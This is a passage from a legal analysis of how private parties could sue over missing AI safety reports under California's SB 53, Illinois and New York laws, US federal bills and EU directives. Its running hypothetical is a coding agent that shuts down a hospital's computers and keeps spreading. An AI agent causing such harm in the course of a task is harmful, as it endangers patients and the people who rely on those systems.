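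A damages claim is weakest where the body that receives a report has the least power to act on it. A hospital suing over a shutdown, for example, would struggle to prove that the company's missing summary caused its losses. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot order a test or stop a model, so the company would argue that the shutdown would have happened anyway. The hospital would have a better argument under the FRONTIER Act, because that House bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model for 45 days.

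A statute can avoid the problem by setting a fixed sum for each breach. Under Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law, a company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A 2026 AI and user data bill before the Illinois General Assembly would likewise let any user "aggrieved by a violation of this Act" sue. Fixed sums suit privacy laws because each breach has identifiable victims. A missing safety report has no obvious victim, unless the whole population counts as one. If each of California's 39 million residents could claim $1,000, a company would owe $39 billion for one missed summary.

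A statute could instead base liability on the harm a model causes. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) proposes that a frontier developer pay for all catastrophic harm its model causes, without the victim having to prove a defect. This would help victims of a disaster, but the developer would owe the same amount whether or not it had filed its reports.

### The citizen suit: the Clean Water Act

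The US Clean Water Act of 1972 lets "any citizen" sue a polluter, and defines a citizen as a person with an interest that the violation affects or may affect. A suit goes through these steps:

1. The plaintiff sends written notice to the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then waits 60 days. The Act waives the wait for some violations, including those of its standards for toxic pollutants.
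2. If the state or the EPA has already gone to court and is "diligently prosecuting" the case, the plaintiff cannot start a separate suit, but may join the government's case if it is in federal court.
3. Otherwise the plaintiff sues in federal court. The violation must be continuing or likely to recur, because the Supreme Court ruled out suits over wholly past violations in *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987).
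4. If the plaintiff proves the violation, the judge can order the polluter to comply and impose a penalty, which in 2025 could reach $68,445 per violation per day. The penalty goes to the US Treasury.
5. The judge can make the polluter pay the winner's legal and expert fees. If the parties want to settle through a court order instead, the federal government has 45 days to review the terms.

The word "diligently" prevents a friendly government lawsuit from protecting a polluter. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a company in South Carolina received a 60-day notice and asked the state to sue it first. The company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The trial judge found that the state had not prosecuted diligently and let the citizens' case go ahead. He later imposed a penalty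 of $405,800.

Citizen suits work under this Act largely because polluters supply the evidence. A discharge permit sets numerical limits and requires its holder to measure what it releases, report the results regularly and certify that they are accurate. The Act makes the discharge figures public even if the company considers them trade secrets. An environmental group can therefore compare the reported figures with the permit's limits, and courts have generally refused to let companies avoid liability by disputing their own measurements. Failing to file a monitoring report also violates the permit, and the missing report shows up in the EPA's public database.

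A plaintiff in an AI case has much less evidence, because the internal-use summary is confidential and the public release summary does not have to contain a number. A citizen suit over a missing summary would therefore need a public register of due dates and filings.

With such a register, an advocacy group could see that a summary due on 31 March had not arrived, send notice on 10 April, and sue after 9 June. If the company files on 8 June, 69 days late, the group probably cannot sue over that one delay, and the company pays nothing. If the company does this every quarter, the group can argue that the violation is recurring and sue anyway.

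The 60-day wait makes less sense for reports of critical safety incidents, because the emergency would usually be over by the time a plaintiff could sue. A statute could waive the wait for suits over these reports, as the Clean Water Act does for some toxic discharges.

### The qui tam suit and the *Zafirov* case

The main American qui tam law is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union army. A person who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth.

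A private person who has evidence of such a fraud files a sealed complaint and gives the evidence to the government. The government has at least 60 days to investigate and often takes years. If it takes over the case, the person normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. If it declines and the person wins alone, the person receives 25 to 30 percent. The government can also have the case dismissed over the person's objection.

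The False Claims Act does not fit an unfiled safety report well, because the missing report costs the government no money. In *Simoneaux v. DuPont* (2016), an employee argued that DuPont had concealed penalties it owed the government by failing to report gas leaks as a federal chemical safety law required. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim because a company does not owe a regulatory penalty until the government has assessed it. A missed filing alone would not be enough, but the Act could apply if a developer sold a model to a federal agency and lied about a safety requirement that mattered to the agency's decision to pay.

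A legislature could instead offer plaintiffs a share of the reporting penalty itself. In employment law, California's Private Attorneys General Act similarly lets an employee sue for penalties that an employer would otherwise owe the state. Since a 2024 reform, employees have received 35 percent of those penalties.

For AI reports, this design would have an advantage over a citizen suit, because an employee may already know about a breach that the public cannot see, and a sealed complaint would keep the details from competitors and attackers. But the employee's reward would depend on the size of the penalty. At the False Claims Act's rates, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would give the employee between $150,000 and $300,000, which is less than many senior AI researchers earn in a year. Under the FRONTIER Act's proposed penalty of $1 million a day, a report 30 days late could bring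 the employee $4.5 million to $9 million.

Federal qui tam suits also face a constitutional challenge. Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, sued several healthcare companies in 2019 for allegedly exaggerating patients' illnesses to get higher Medicare payments. The government declined to take over the case. In September 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed it, holding that a person who enforces federal law in court so independently is an officer of the United States. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint such officers, and none of them had appointed Zafirov.

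The main counterargument is that the first Congress, which included several people who had helped write the Constitution, passed a number of laws with qui tam provisions. Before Mizelle ruled, federal appeals courts, including the Fifth and Ninth Circuits, had upheld the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions. They reasoned that a private plaintiff holds no government office and that the government keeps enough control of the case.

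Zafirov and the federal government appealed, and the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, heard the case in December 2025. Its decision will not bind courts elsewhere. The Supreme Court could settle the question nationally, and three of its justices suggested in a 2023 case that it should consider it.

The challenge matters more for a federal AI law than for a state one. The Appointments Clause governs officers of the United States, so it would not stop California from letting a private person collect penalties on the state's behalf in state court.

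### What the three state laws say now

None of the three state laws uses any of these designs for its reporting duties, though their wording differs. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* provides that "Nothing in this Act shall be construed to establish a private right of action" over violations. The equivalent wording in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) is slightly broader, covering anything that might "establish, authorize or create a private right of action".

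California's SB 53 has no such sentence. The text archived by AGORA provides only that the state recovers the penalty "in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". This clearly prevents a private person from collecting the penalty, but it does not address whether someone could ask for a different remedy, such as a court order to file.

All three laws also leave existing rights and remedies in place, so the disclaimers do not abolish claims under other laws. New York's section specifically preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused an alleged injury. That argument would be useful mainly in a lawsuit over harm, which suggests that the legislature expected such lawsuits to continue. Whether a plaintiff could use a reporting violation in such a lawsuit depends on the existing law that the claim relies on.

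### Whistleblower suits over retaliation

California's SB 53 lets one private group sue, namely employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law's transparency chapter, which includes the reporting duties. These protected recipients do not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

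Suppose an employee on a company's risk team tells the Attorney General that the company skipped an internal-use summary, and the company fires her. If she sues, she has to prove that she had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law, but not that the summary was due. She must also show that her disclosure probably contributed to the firing. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons.

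An employee who sues can ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order.

Law firms describe this remedy differently. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* calls it a private right of action with legal fees for employees who win, while Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) concludes that relief is limited to court orders and fees. The new section does not expressly provide for damages, but its remedies are in addition to those under all other state laws. An employee could therefore add a claim for damages under California's general whistleblower statute, which also covers workers outside the risk team and protects reports made to any government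 agency.

Illinois bans retaliation in similar words and adds its emergency management agency to those an employee may tell. But the disclaimer covers the whole AI Act, including that ban, so an employee would sue under the state's older Whistleblower Act. The Whistleblower Act already lets employees sue for remedies such as reinstatement and back pay, and SB 315 amends it to protect anyone who reports an AI violation in good faith.

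Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions. The state's general labour law still protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, and lets them sue over retaliation.

These lawsuits protect an employee who reveals that a summary is missing, but they do not directly make the company file it. The employee's case may produce documents that help the Attorney General, who still has to decide whether to enforce the duty to file.

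### Bills that would allow suits over harm

Several proposals in Congress would make it easier for private people to sue AI companies. They focus on harm, so a company's failure to file a report would matter mainly as evidence in a lawsuit.

The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, by Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Developers could be sued for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling an unreasonably dangerous or defective product, but the Act does not list failure to report to the government as a ground for suing. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years of when the plaintiff discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Companies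 could not use their contracts to waive these rights.

A plaintiff might still try to sue over a reporting breach under another clause, which treats a product that violates a product safety statute as defective because of inadequate warnings. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state legislation. A court would have to decide whether a law like SB 53 is a product safety statute. The argument is plausible for the public release summary, which tells customers about a model's risks, but weak for the internal-use summary, which no customer would have read even if the company had sent it.

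Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a separate draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it is meant to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, it would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages. On that description, the hospital in the example above could sue over what the agent did to its computers. The hospital might use the missing summary to help show that the company knew about the danger, but it would be seeking compensation for the harm the agent caused.

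In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much broader draft bill, the Trump America AI Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that people could sue developers for negligence, for breach of warranty, or under strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. Covered harms would include physical injury, financial loss, damaged reputation and psychological anguish. If a product's design was "manifestly unreasonable", the plaintiff would not have to prove that a safer alternative existed.

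The closest thing to a reporting duty in Blackburn's draft is its federal testing programme. An advanced developer that refused to take part could face fines of at least $1 million a day. The law firm describing these fines does not mention a private suit over a refusal. If the draft allows none, it would keep the usual division, with private claims for injury and public penalties for withholding information.

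Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have also proposed a narrower bill on hacking. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Here too, the liability would come from the attack and not from failing to report it to the government.

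### Collective actions in the European Union

Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020, the plaintiffs are organisations. Each member state designates "qualified entities", usually consumer associations, which can sue a business for breaking any EU law listed in the directive if the breach harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. The AI Act contains a provision that adds it to the list.

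A qualified entity can ask for an order to stop the breach, compensation on consumers' behalf, or both. It can get the order without proving that any consumer lost money or that the business was careless. A court can order the business to produce evidence once the entity has presented the evidence it reasonably can. The losing side generally pays the winner's costs.

A suit over an unfiled AI safety report would be open to objection because the Model Report comes from a voluntary code. The entity would have a clearer case if a company failed to evaluate a model or report a serious incident, since the AI Act itself requires both. It would also have to explain how the breach might harm consumers, which is easier for a chatbot that millions of people use than for a model used only inside the company.

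The company could also argue that the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The entity could reply that this rule divides work among public authorities, and that legislators put the whole Act on the Directive's list without excluding those duties. The entity's reading of the text seems stronger, but a court might prefer to leave technical judgements about frontier models to the Commission.

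### A model clause

An American drafter who wanted a citizen suit for missing reports could start with a clause like this:

> (1) By each due date, a large frontier developer shall send the Office either the internal-use summary that this Act requires or a signed statement that it made no assessment in the period. The Office shall publish each due date and filing date. (2) A person whose interests may be adversely affected by a missed filing may sue the developer for an order to file and for a penalty of up to $10,000 for each day of delay, payable to the State. (3) The person shall first give the developer, the Office and the Attorney General 60 days' notice. No suit may begin if the Attorney General is diligently prosecuting a case over the same filing, or if the developer files within the 60 days and has missed no other due date in the past two years. (4) The court shall award reasonable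 legal fees to a plaintiff who wins or whose suit causes the developer to file.

The first paragraph is the most important because it would make it unlawful for a company to send nothing. A plaintiff could prove that breach from the register alone, without seeing any secrets.

The second paragraph specifies who can sue and who gets the money. The wording "any person" would allow more plaintiffs to sue, although a federal court would still require each to show a personal injury. The penalty for a 90-day delay could reach $900,000, close to California's present maximum for a violation, but it would keep rising until the company filed. A drafter could turn the clause into a qui tam provision by giving the plaintiff a share of the penalty. For a damages claim, the drafter would replace the penalty with the plaintiff's losses and decide whether she must prove that the missing report caused them.

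In the third paragraph, the drafter has to choose between getting the report quickly and punishing the delay. If a company can always avoid a lawsuit by filing on the 59th day, it has little reason to file on time, but if it gains nothing by filing after a notice, it may prefer to contest the lawsuit. Under the clause, a company can avoid a lawsuit over an isolated lapse but not over repeated ones.

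The last few words of the fee provision matter because the Supreme Court held in *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001) that a plaintiff is not a "prevailing party" under federal fee laws merely because its lawsuit persuaded the defendant to change its conduct. If the provision awarded fees only to a "prevailing party", a company could wait until a group had paid for a lawsuit, then file the report and owe none of the group's legal fees.

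The clause does not cover false or empty summaries, because an outsider would need to read them to prove the breach. A drafter could add a qui tam provision limited to these summaries, since an employee who helped with the assessment may already know what the summary left out.

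## Private lawsuits where the statute authorises none

No AI reporting law authorises private lawsuits, so a private plaintiff has to find a right to sue in older law. There are several ways to do this, but most work better against a company that published a false safety summary than against one that never sent its confidential summary to the state.

### Implied rights of action

Courts sometimes conclude that a legislature meant to let private people sue even though the statute doesn't say so. The US federal test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Alabama gave its driver's licence exams only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued under a federal regulation that barred recipients of federal money from using methods with a discriminatory effect. The Court ruled five to four that she had no right to sue. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that without evidence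 that Congress intended to create a private remedy, courts may not create one, "no matter how desirable that might be as a ...".

Under this test, a statute that gives orders to a regulated company without conferring rights on anyone else is poor evidence of such an intention. A statute that already provides another means of enforcement is even weaker evidence. SB 53 has both features, since it orders developers to send summaries and lets the Attorney General sue for penalties. It also lets employees sue over retaliation, so the legislature knew how to create a private remedy when it wanted one.

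California's courts apply their own test to California statutes, but they also look for legislative intent. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the state's supreme court held that a card dealer could not sue under a law on tips because neither its text nor its history showed that the legislature meant to allow it. A plaintiff could point out that SB 53, in the text archived by AGORA, requires courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", but this is weak support for a remedy the Act never mentions. In New York and Illinois, the express disclaimers rule out the argument.

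### Unreported product hazards

Plaintiffs have failed even under a statute that gave them a right to sue. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 requires companies to tell the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission as soon as they learn of a dangerous defect. It also lets injured people sue a company that knowingly broke a product safety rule or "any other rule or order" issued by the Commission. The Commission had issued rules on reporting, so injured consumers argued that they could sue a company for failing to report a defect.

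The leading decision is the Eighth Circuit's *Drake v. Honeywell, Inc.* (1986). Vicki Lynn Drake was hurt when a gas water heater exploded. She claimed that Honeywell already knew of a defect in the heater's control knob, and that a report would have led to a timely repair or recall. The trial judge let the claim proceed, reasoning that a reporting rule is plainly a "rule".

The appeals court reversed. Congress had allowed private suits over breaches of the Commission's rules but not over breaches of the Act, and the duty to report came from the Act. The Commission's reporting rules only explained that duty, so in the judges' view nobody could violate them separately.

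The judges also doubted that anyone could prove causation. Drake would have had to show that the Commission, after receiving a report, would have held a hearing, found a serious defect and ordered a remedy that prevented her injury. An ordinary product liability claim required only a dangerous defect that caused the injury, and Drake had also brought such claims.

The court knew that companies were failing to report. In 1984 the Commission had complained that companies were substantially underreporting the most serious hazards. They had reported only five of the 25 most serious cases it opened in 1983 (Griffin 1987, *Swenson v. Emerson Electric Co*). The court left Congress to decide whether private suits would help.

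Most courts have followed *Drake*. *Flynn et al v. Roanoke Companies Group, Inc. et al* (2009), in the Northern District of Georgia, involved a couple of hundred lawsuits over a spray-on grout sealer that allegedly damaged users' lungs. The plaintiffs said that complaints began by 13 May 2005 but that the companies did not tell the Commission until 17 June. The judge relied on *Drake* and *Sandoval* to dismiss the claims over the late report, and listed four other federal appeals courts that agreed. A "sizable minority" of courts disagreed, including Minnesota's supreme court and the federal trial court for the Northern District of New York in *Young v. Robertshaw Controls Co* (1983). The manufacturer in *Young* argued unsuccessfully that the Commission's power to seek penalties ruled out lawsuits by consumers.

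A drafter could avoid the dispute over rules by authorising suits for breaches of the statute itself, but causation would remain a problem. The Eighth Circuit found it too speculative to ask what the Commission would have done with a report, even though the Commission can order a recall. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot order anything, so causation would be even harder to prove there.

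### California's unfair competition law

California's unfair competition law can let plaintiffs sue over violations of a statute that does not itself authorise private lawsuits. It forbids any "unlawful" business practice, and courts use other statutes to decide what is unlawful. In the California Supreme Court's *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers accused the bank of breaking a federal law on disclosing account terms. Congress had repealed the provision that let customers sue for damages under that law but had kept a clause preserving consistent state laws. The court let the case proceed, reasoning that the customers were enforcing California's ban on unfair competition and using the federal law only to show that the bank's conduct was unlawful.

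Under *Rose*, a statute's lack of a private right of action is not enough to block an unfair competition claim based on it. The statute must actually bar the suit or clearly permit the conduct. SB 53's restriction to the Attorney General covers only "a civil penalty described in this section", which a private plaintiff under the unfair competition law cannot collect anyway. Such a plaintiff can ask only for a court order or restitution (the return of money). SB 53 also provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the unfair competition law already existed when the legislature wrote this.

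A developer would reply that the word "only" shows the legislature wanted a single enforcer. The law firm Seyfarth reads *Rose* and its companion case, *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), as prohibiting "unlawful" claims where the legislature specifically intended to preclude private suits. *Zhang* concerned an insurance statute that the California Supreme Court had earlier interpreted as giving private people no right to sue. The court allowed the policyholder's claim because she also accused the insurer of false advertising, which was unlawful independently of that statute. The plaintiff has the better argument on SB 53's text, because the legislature restricted one remedy and expressly preserved the rest. Even if a court disagreed, a customer could still challenge a false release summary as false advertising.

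The harder requirement comes from Proposition 64, which California voters passed in 2004. Before then, anyone could sue under the unfair competition law on behalf of the public. Now a private plaintiff must have lost money or property as a result of the unlawful practice. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), people who bought locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." met this requirement by alleging that they would not otherwise have bought them.

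A business could make the same argument if it paid for a model because it believed a false release summary. It could recover some of its money and perhaps get an order to correct the summary. An advocacy group could not make this argument, because it bought nothing. Customers could not easily sue over a missing internal-use summary, because they would never have seen it and so could not have relied on it when spending money. A competitor might say it lost sales to a company that skipped its safety paperwork, but it would have to trace the lost sales to the missing document.

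Unlike private plaintiffs, district attorneys and the city attorneys of California's largest cities can sue under the unfair competition law without showing lost money, and can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If SB 53 does not bar such suits, they could seek an order to file a missing summary, as the Attorney General could.

New York's closest equivalent, its consumer protection law, forbids deceptive practices but not everything unlawful. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), the state's highest court refused to let customers use this law to enforce a separate statute that gave them no right to sue. Failing to file a confidential report deceives no consumer, so the claim would probably fail in New York.

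### Negligence per se

If a model injures someone, the victim can sue the developer for negligence without relying on any AI statute. A breach of the reporting duty might make this easier through negligence per se, a doctrine that treats a violation of a safety law as carelessness. California's Evidence Code presumes carelessness if four conditions hold:

- the defendant broke a statute;
- the breach caused death or injury to a person or property;
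- the harm was of the kind the statute aims to prevent;
- the victim belonged to the group the statute aims to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

*Landeros v. Flood* (1976) shows that the doctrine can cover a failure to report. A California doctor treated an injured baby and sent her home, where she was hurt again. State law required doctors to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. The state's supreme court held that the child could sue him on the theory that a report would have led officials to protect her. But to rely on the reporting law, she had to prove that he had actually recognised the abuse.

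In the earlier example of the coding agent that shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could show a breach and probably a harm of the right kind, but it would again struggle to prove causation. This is because the Office of Emergency Services cannot stop a model the way child-protection officials can remove a child from danger.

SB 53's 24-hour duty to report emergencies fits the doctrine much better. Suppose the agent has already injured a patient at one hospital, and the developer knows it is spreading but tells nobody for three days. A second hospital could argue that a call to the police or to cybersecurity officials would have given it time to disconnect its systems. The hospital would not have to prove that an agency would have ordered anything, because the warning alone would have been useful. The legislature also found that timely incident reports are essential to an effective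 government response, which supports the hospital's claim.

The New York and Illinois disclaimers do not clearly prevent this use of a breach. They deny a right to sue under the AI statutes, but the hospital would be suing for negligence and using the breach as evidence. A court could still decide that a paperwork duty does not define how carefully a developer must control its model.

### Unreported device injuries

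A manufacturer may also have a duty to warn its customers of dangers. Courts disagree about whether failing to report injuries to a regulator can break that duty. The main cases concern medical devices.

Two Supreme Court decisions leave plaintiffs few claims they can bring. *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) concerned a consultant who had allegedly lied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get bone screws approved. The Court held that federal law displaced the patients' claims, because the alleged lie wronged the agency, which had its own powers to punish it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that patients could not use state law to impose stricter safety requirements on a device than the FDA had. A patient must therefore accuse the manufacturer of something that federal law forbids, but base the claim on a duty that state law imposes independently.

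In *Stengel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2013), the Ninth Circuit let Richard Stengel sue under state law over Medtronic's alleged failure to report a danger to the FDA. In 2000 doctors implanted a Medtronic pump that delivered painkillers to his spine, and in 2005 it left him permanently paralysed. His complaint alleged that Medtronic had learned of the danger before then and had not told the FDA. Inspectors discovered this in late 2006 and early 2007, and Medtronic recalled the device in March 2008. All 11 judges agreed that Stengel could sue, because Arizona's general duty of reasonable care ran parallel to the federal duty to report.

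A concurring judge acknowledged that Stengel had framed his claim this way because *Riegel* was an obstacle to the more natural complaint, that Medtronic should have warned doctors. Yeary (2013), a critic writing on a defence lawyers' blog, read the concurrence as openly stating that this type of claim is a way to evade *Riegel*. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 2014 (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Reinforces Need for Robust Adverse Event Reporting Process*, 2014).

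The Fifth Circuit had already allowed a similar claim. Public Citizen's *Hughes v. Boston Scientific Corp* describes a Mississippi woman who was severely burned when a medical device malfunctioned during a procedure. The device used hot salt water to treat heavy menstrual bleeding. According to Midpage's *Hughes v. Boston Scientific Corp*, the manufacturer had used a formula to decide which burns to report, and in 2008 the FDA told it to abandon the formula and report them all. The Fifth Circuit (2011) let only the part of her failure-to-warn claim that rested on breaches of the FDA's reporting rules proceed.

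According to Bexis (2025), on the same defence lawyers' blog, other appeals courts, including the Third, Sixth, Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits, have held that federal law displaces failure-to-report claims. The Fifth and Ninth allow such claims if state law does, and the Second is stricter than either.

That condition has become a serious obstacle. In *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), Arizona's supreme court held that Arizona law contains no duty to warn the FDA, which removed the basis for claims like Stengel's in his own state. A court applying Texas law reached the same conclusion in a case against another device maker, according to Midpage's *Bulox v. CooperSurgical, Inc*. However, a California appeals court accepted a failure-to-report claim in *Coleman v. Medtronic* (2014).

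SB 53 is a state law, so a California plaintiff would not face the objection in *Buckman* about interfering with a federal agency, but would have trouble showing that the failure to report caused the harm. The FDA publishes many injury reports in a searchable database, so a report to the agency can reach the doctors who choose a device. California's reports are confidential, so a hospital would probably not have seen them even if the developer had filed on time. The hospital would do better to argue that the developer should have warned it directly, and to use the missing summary as evidence that the developer knew of the danger and kept quiet.

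### Investors

Shareholders can sue over false safety statements without an AI statute. Their opportunities to do so grew when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, an investor must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that the investor relied on it and lost money when the truth emerged. Courts usually presume reliance for widely traded shares, because the market price reflects what the company has told the public.

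Failing to file a report is not fraud in itself. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that silence violates the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that skips an internal-use summary and never mentions the subject has probably not defrauded anyone. But if it claims in its annual report that it complies with all AI safety reporting laws, investors can challenge that statement.

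The statement also has to be specific. Courts treat "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead an investor, but a false number can be specific enough. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, shareholders of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, sued over its claims about safety, including published injury rates that they said were false. The judge refused to dismiss the case, and the company that had bought Massey later settled it for $265 million, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

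SB 53 may help plaintiffs prove what executives knew, which is often the hardest part of their case. It requires large developers to let risk staff report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee had reported that a published summary was false, executives who later repeated its claims could not easily argue that they didn't know.

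Investors who bought shares issued in a public offering have a simpler claim under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. If the registration statement contained an important falsehood, the company is liable even if it made an honest mistake. But the damages depend on the share price. An investor who paid $80 in the offering and still holds the shares when the suit begins can claim up to $20 a share if they are then worth $60, and nothing if they are worth $100.

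Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court allowed such a suit against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI company who never asked about its safety reports could face a similar claim, but a board with a working oversight system would be fairly well protected.

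All these suits compensate investors or the company for financial losses. If the share price never falls, a false safety statement may go unchallenged however dangerous the model is.

### What federal preemption would remove

Federal law can displace state law if Congress expressly provides for it or if a court finds that a state rule conflicts with a federal one. No federal statute yet displaces the state AI reporting laws in either way. According to Leake & Andersson, a December 2025 executive order directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The task force still has to persuade a court that a state law is invalid.

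The Great American AI Act draft would have replaced the three states' reporting rules with federal ones for three years. According to the FAQ from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, it would have preserved common-law remedies, including product liability claims, and general laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy. The hospital could therefore still have sued for negligence over the loss of its computers.

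Claims based on the missing report would have been weaker. With California's duty displaced, the hospital would have had to rely on the developer's failure to report to the federal testing office. The developer would have cited *Buckman* and argued that the claim existed only because of a federal disclosure rule. The clause preserving common-law claims would have helped the hospital but might not have saved the claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a similar clause in a car safety law did not protect a lawsuit that conflicted with federal policy on airbags.

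Unfair competition suits could still have been possible in a different form, because *Rose* allows a plaintiff to use a federal statute to define what is unlawful if Congress has left room for consistent state laws. The FAQ's list of general laws the draft would preserve omits unfair competition, but the list is only illustrative. The same uncertainty would arise under the FRONTIER Act, which would also override state reporting rules. The AI LEAD Act, the Senate's product liability bill, would leave more room for state law. Leake & Andersson explain that it would displace state law only where the two conflict and would let states adopt stronger protections.

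### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give injured people two advantages that American plaintiffs lack. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

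One advantage is access to a company's internal documents, which plaintiffs in many European countries have had little power to obtain. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. An injured person could ask for the Model Report that a developer prepared for the EU AI Office, including its test results. The reporting duty would then help the claimant even if the developer had complied with it.

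The other advantage is that a court must presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose evidence as ordered, or if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut each presumption.

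A missing report might not trigger the presumption that a product is defective because it breached mandatory safety requirements. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks looks like such a requirement, but a late incident report does not make the model less safe. The Model Report comes from a voluntary code, so failing to write one does not by itself break a mandatory rule. A developer with no report to hand over may still find it harder to rebut a presumption that its product was defective.

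Only individuals can claim under the Directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property or data used only for professional purposes. In the earlier example, a patient hurt by the shutdown could sue under the Directive if the agent counted as a product on the market, but the hospital could not recover the cost of its computers. Because the developer used the agent only inside the company, the patient would probably have to rely on national negligence law instead.

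## Who is injured by a missing report

Even if Congress let private people sue over missing safety reports, federal courts would turn away any plaintiff whom the missing report had not injured. The Constitution limits those courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and judges have derived the requirement of standing from these words. The majority in the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about credit reports, listed three things a plaintiff must show:

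- an injury that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent;
- that the defendant probably caused the injury;
- that a court could probably remedy it.

Injury, causation and redress are each hard to show when the missing report was owed to the government. The company owes the report to an office, so no particular citizen loses anything when it is missing. If a model later hurts someone, the office might not have prevented the harm even if it had received the report. And once the company files late, a judge may have nothing left to order that would help the plaintiff.

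### The chemical reports that came seven years late

The closest precedent is *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), which concerned a 1986 federal law on hazardous chemicals. The law requires companies that use these chemicals to file yearly forms with government agencies, stating how much of each chemical they have on site and, for toxic ones, how much they release into the environment. "Any person" can sue a company that does not file, after 60 days' notice, unless the EPA is already pursuing the company.

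The Steel Company, a small manufacturer in Chicago, had filed none of these forms since the first deadlines in 1988. In 1995 an environmental group, Citizens for a Better Environment, sent it a notice, and the company then filed every overdue form. The EPA decided not to act, and when the 60 days ended, the group sued.

The trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it. The Supreme Court had agreed to decide whether the law allowed suits over reports that a company had since filed. Instead it ordered the case dismissed because the group lacked standing. Justice Scalia's majority opinion did not decide whether going without the information was an injury. It rejected each remedy the group had asked for:

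- A declaration that the company had broken the law would have been worthless, because nobody disputed it.
- Penalties of $25,000 a day for each violation would have gone to the US Treasury, not to the group.
- Repayment of the group's legal costs would have helped it, but a plaintiff cannot get standing by suing for the cost of the lawsuit.
- Permission to inspect the company's premises and records, and copies of its reports to the EPA, could only have deterred future violations. The group had not alleged that any were continuing or imminent.

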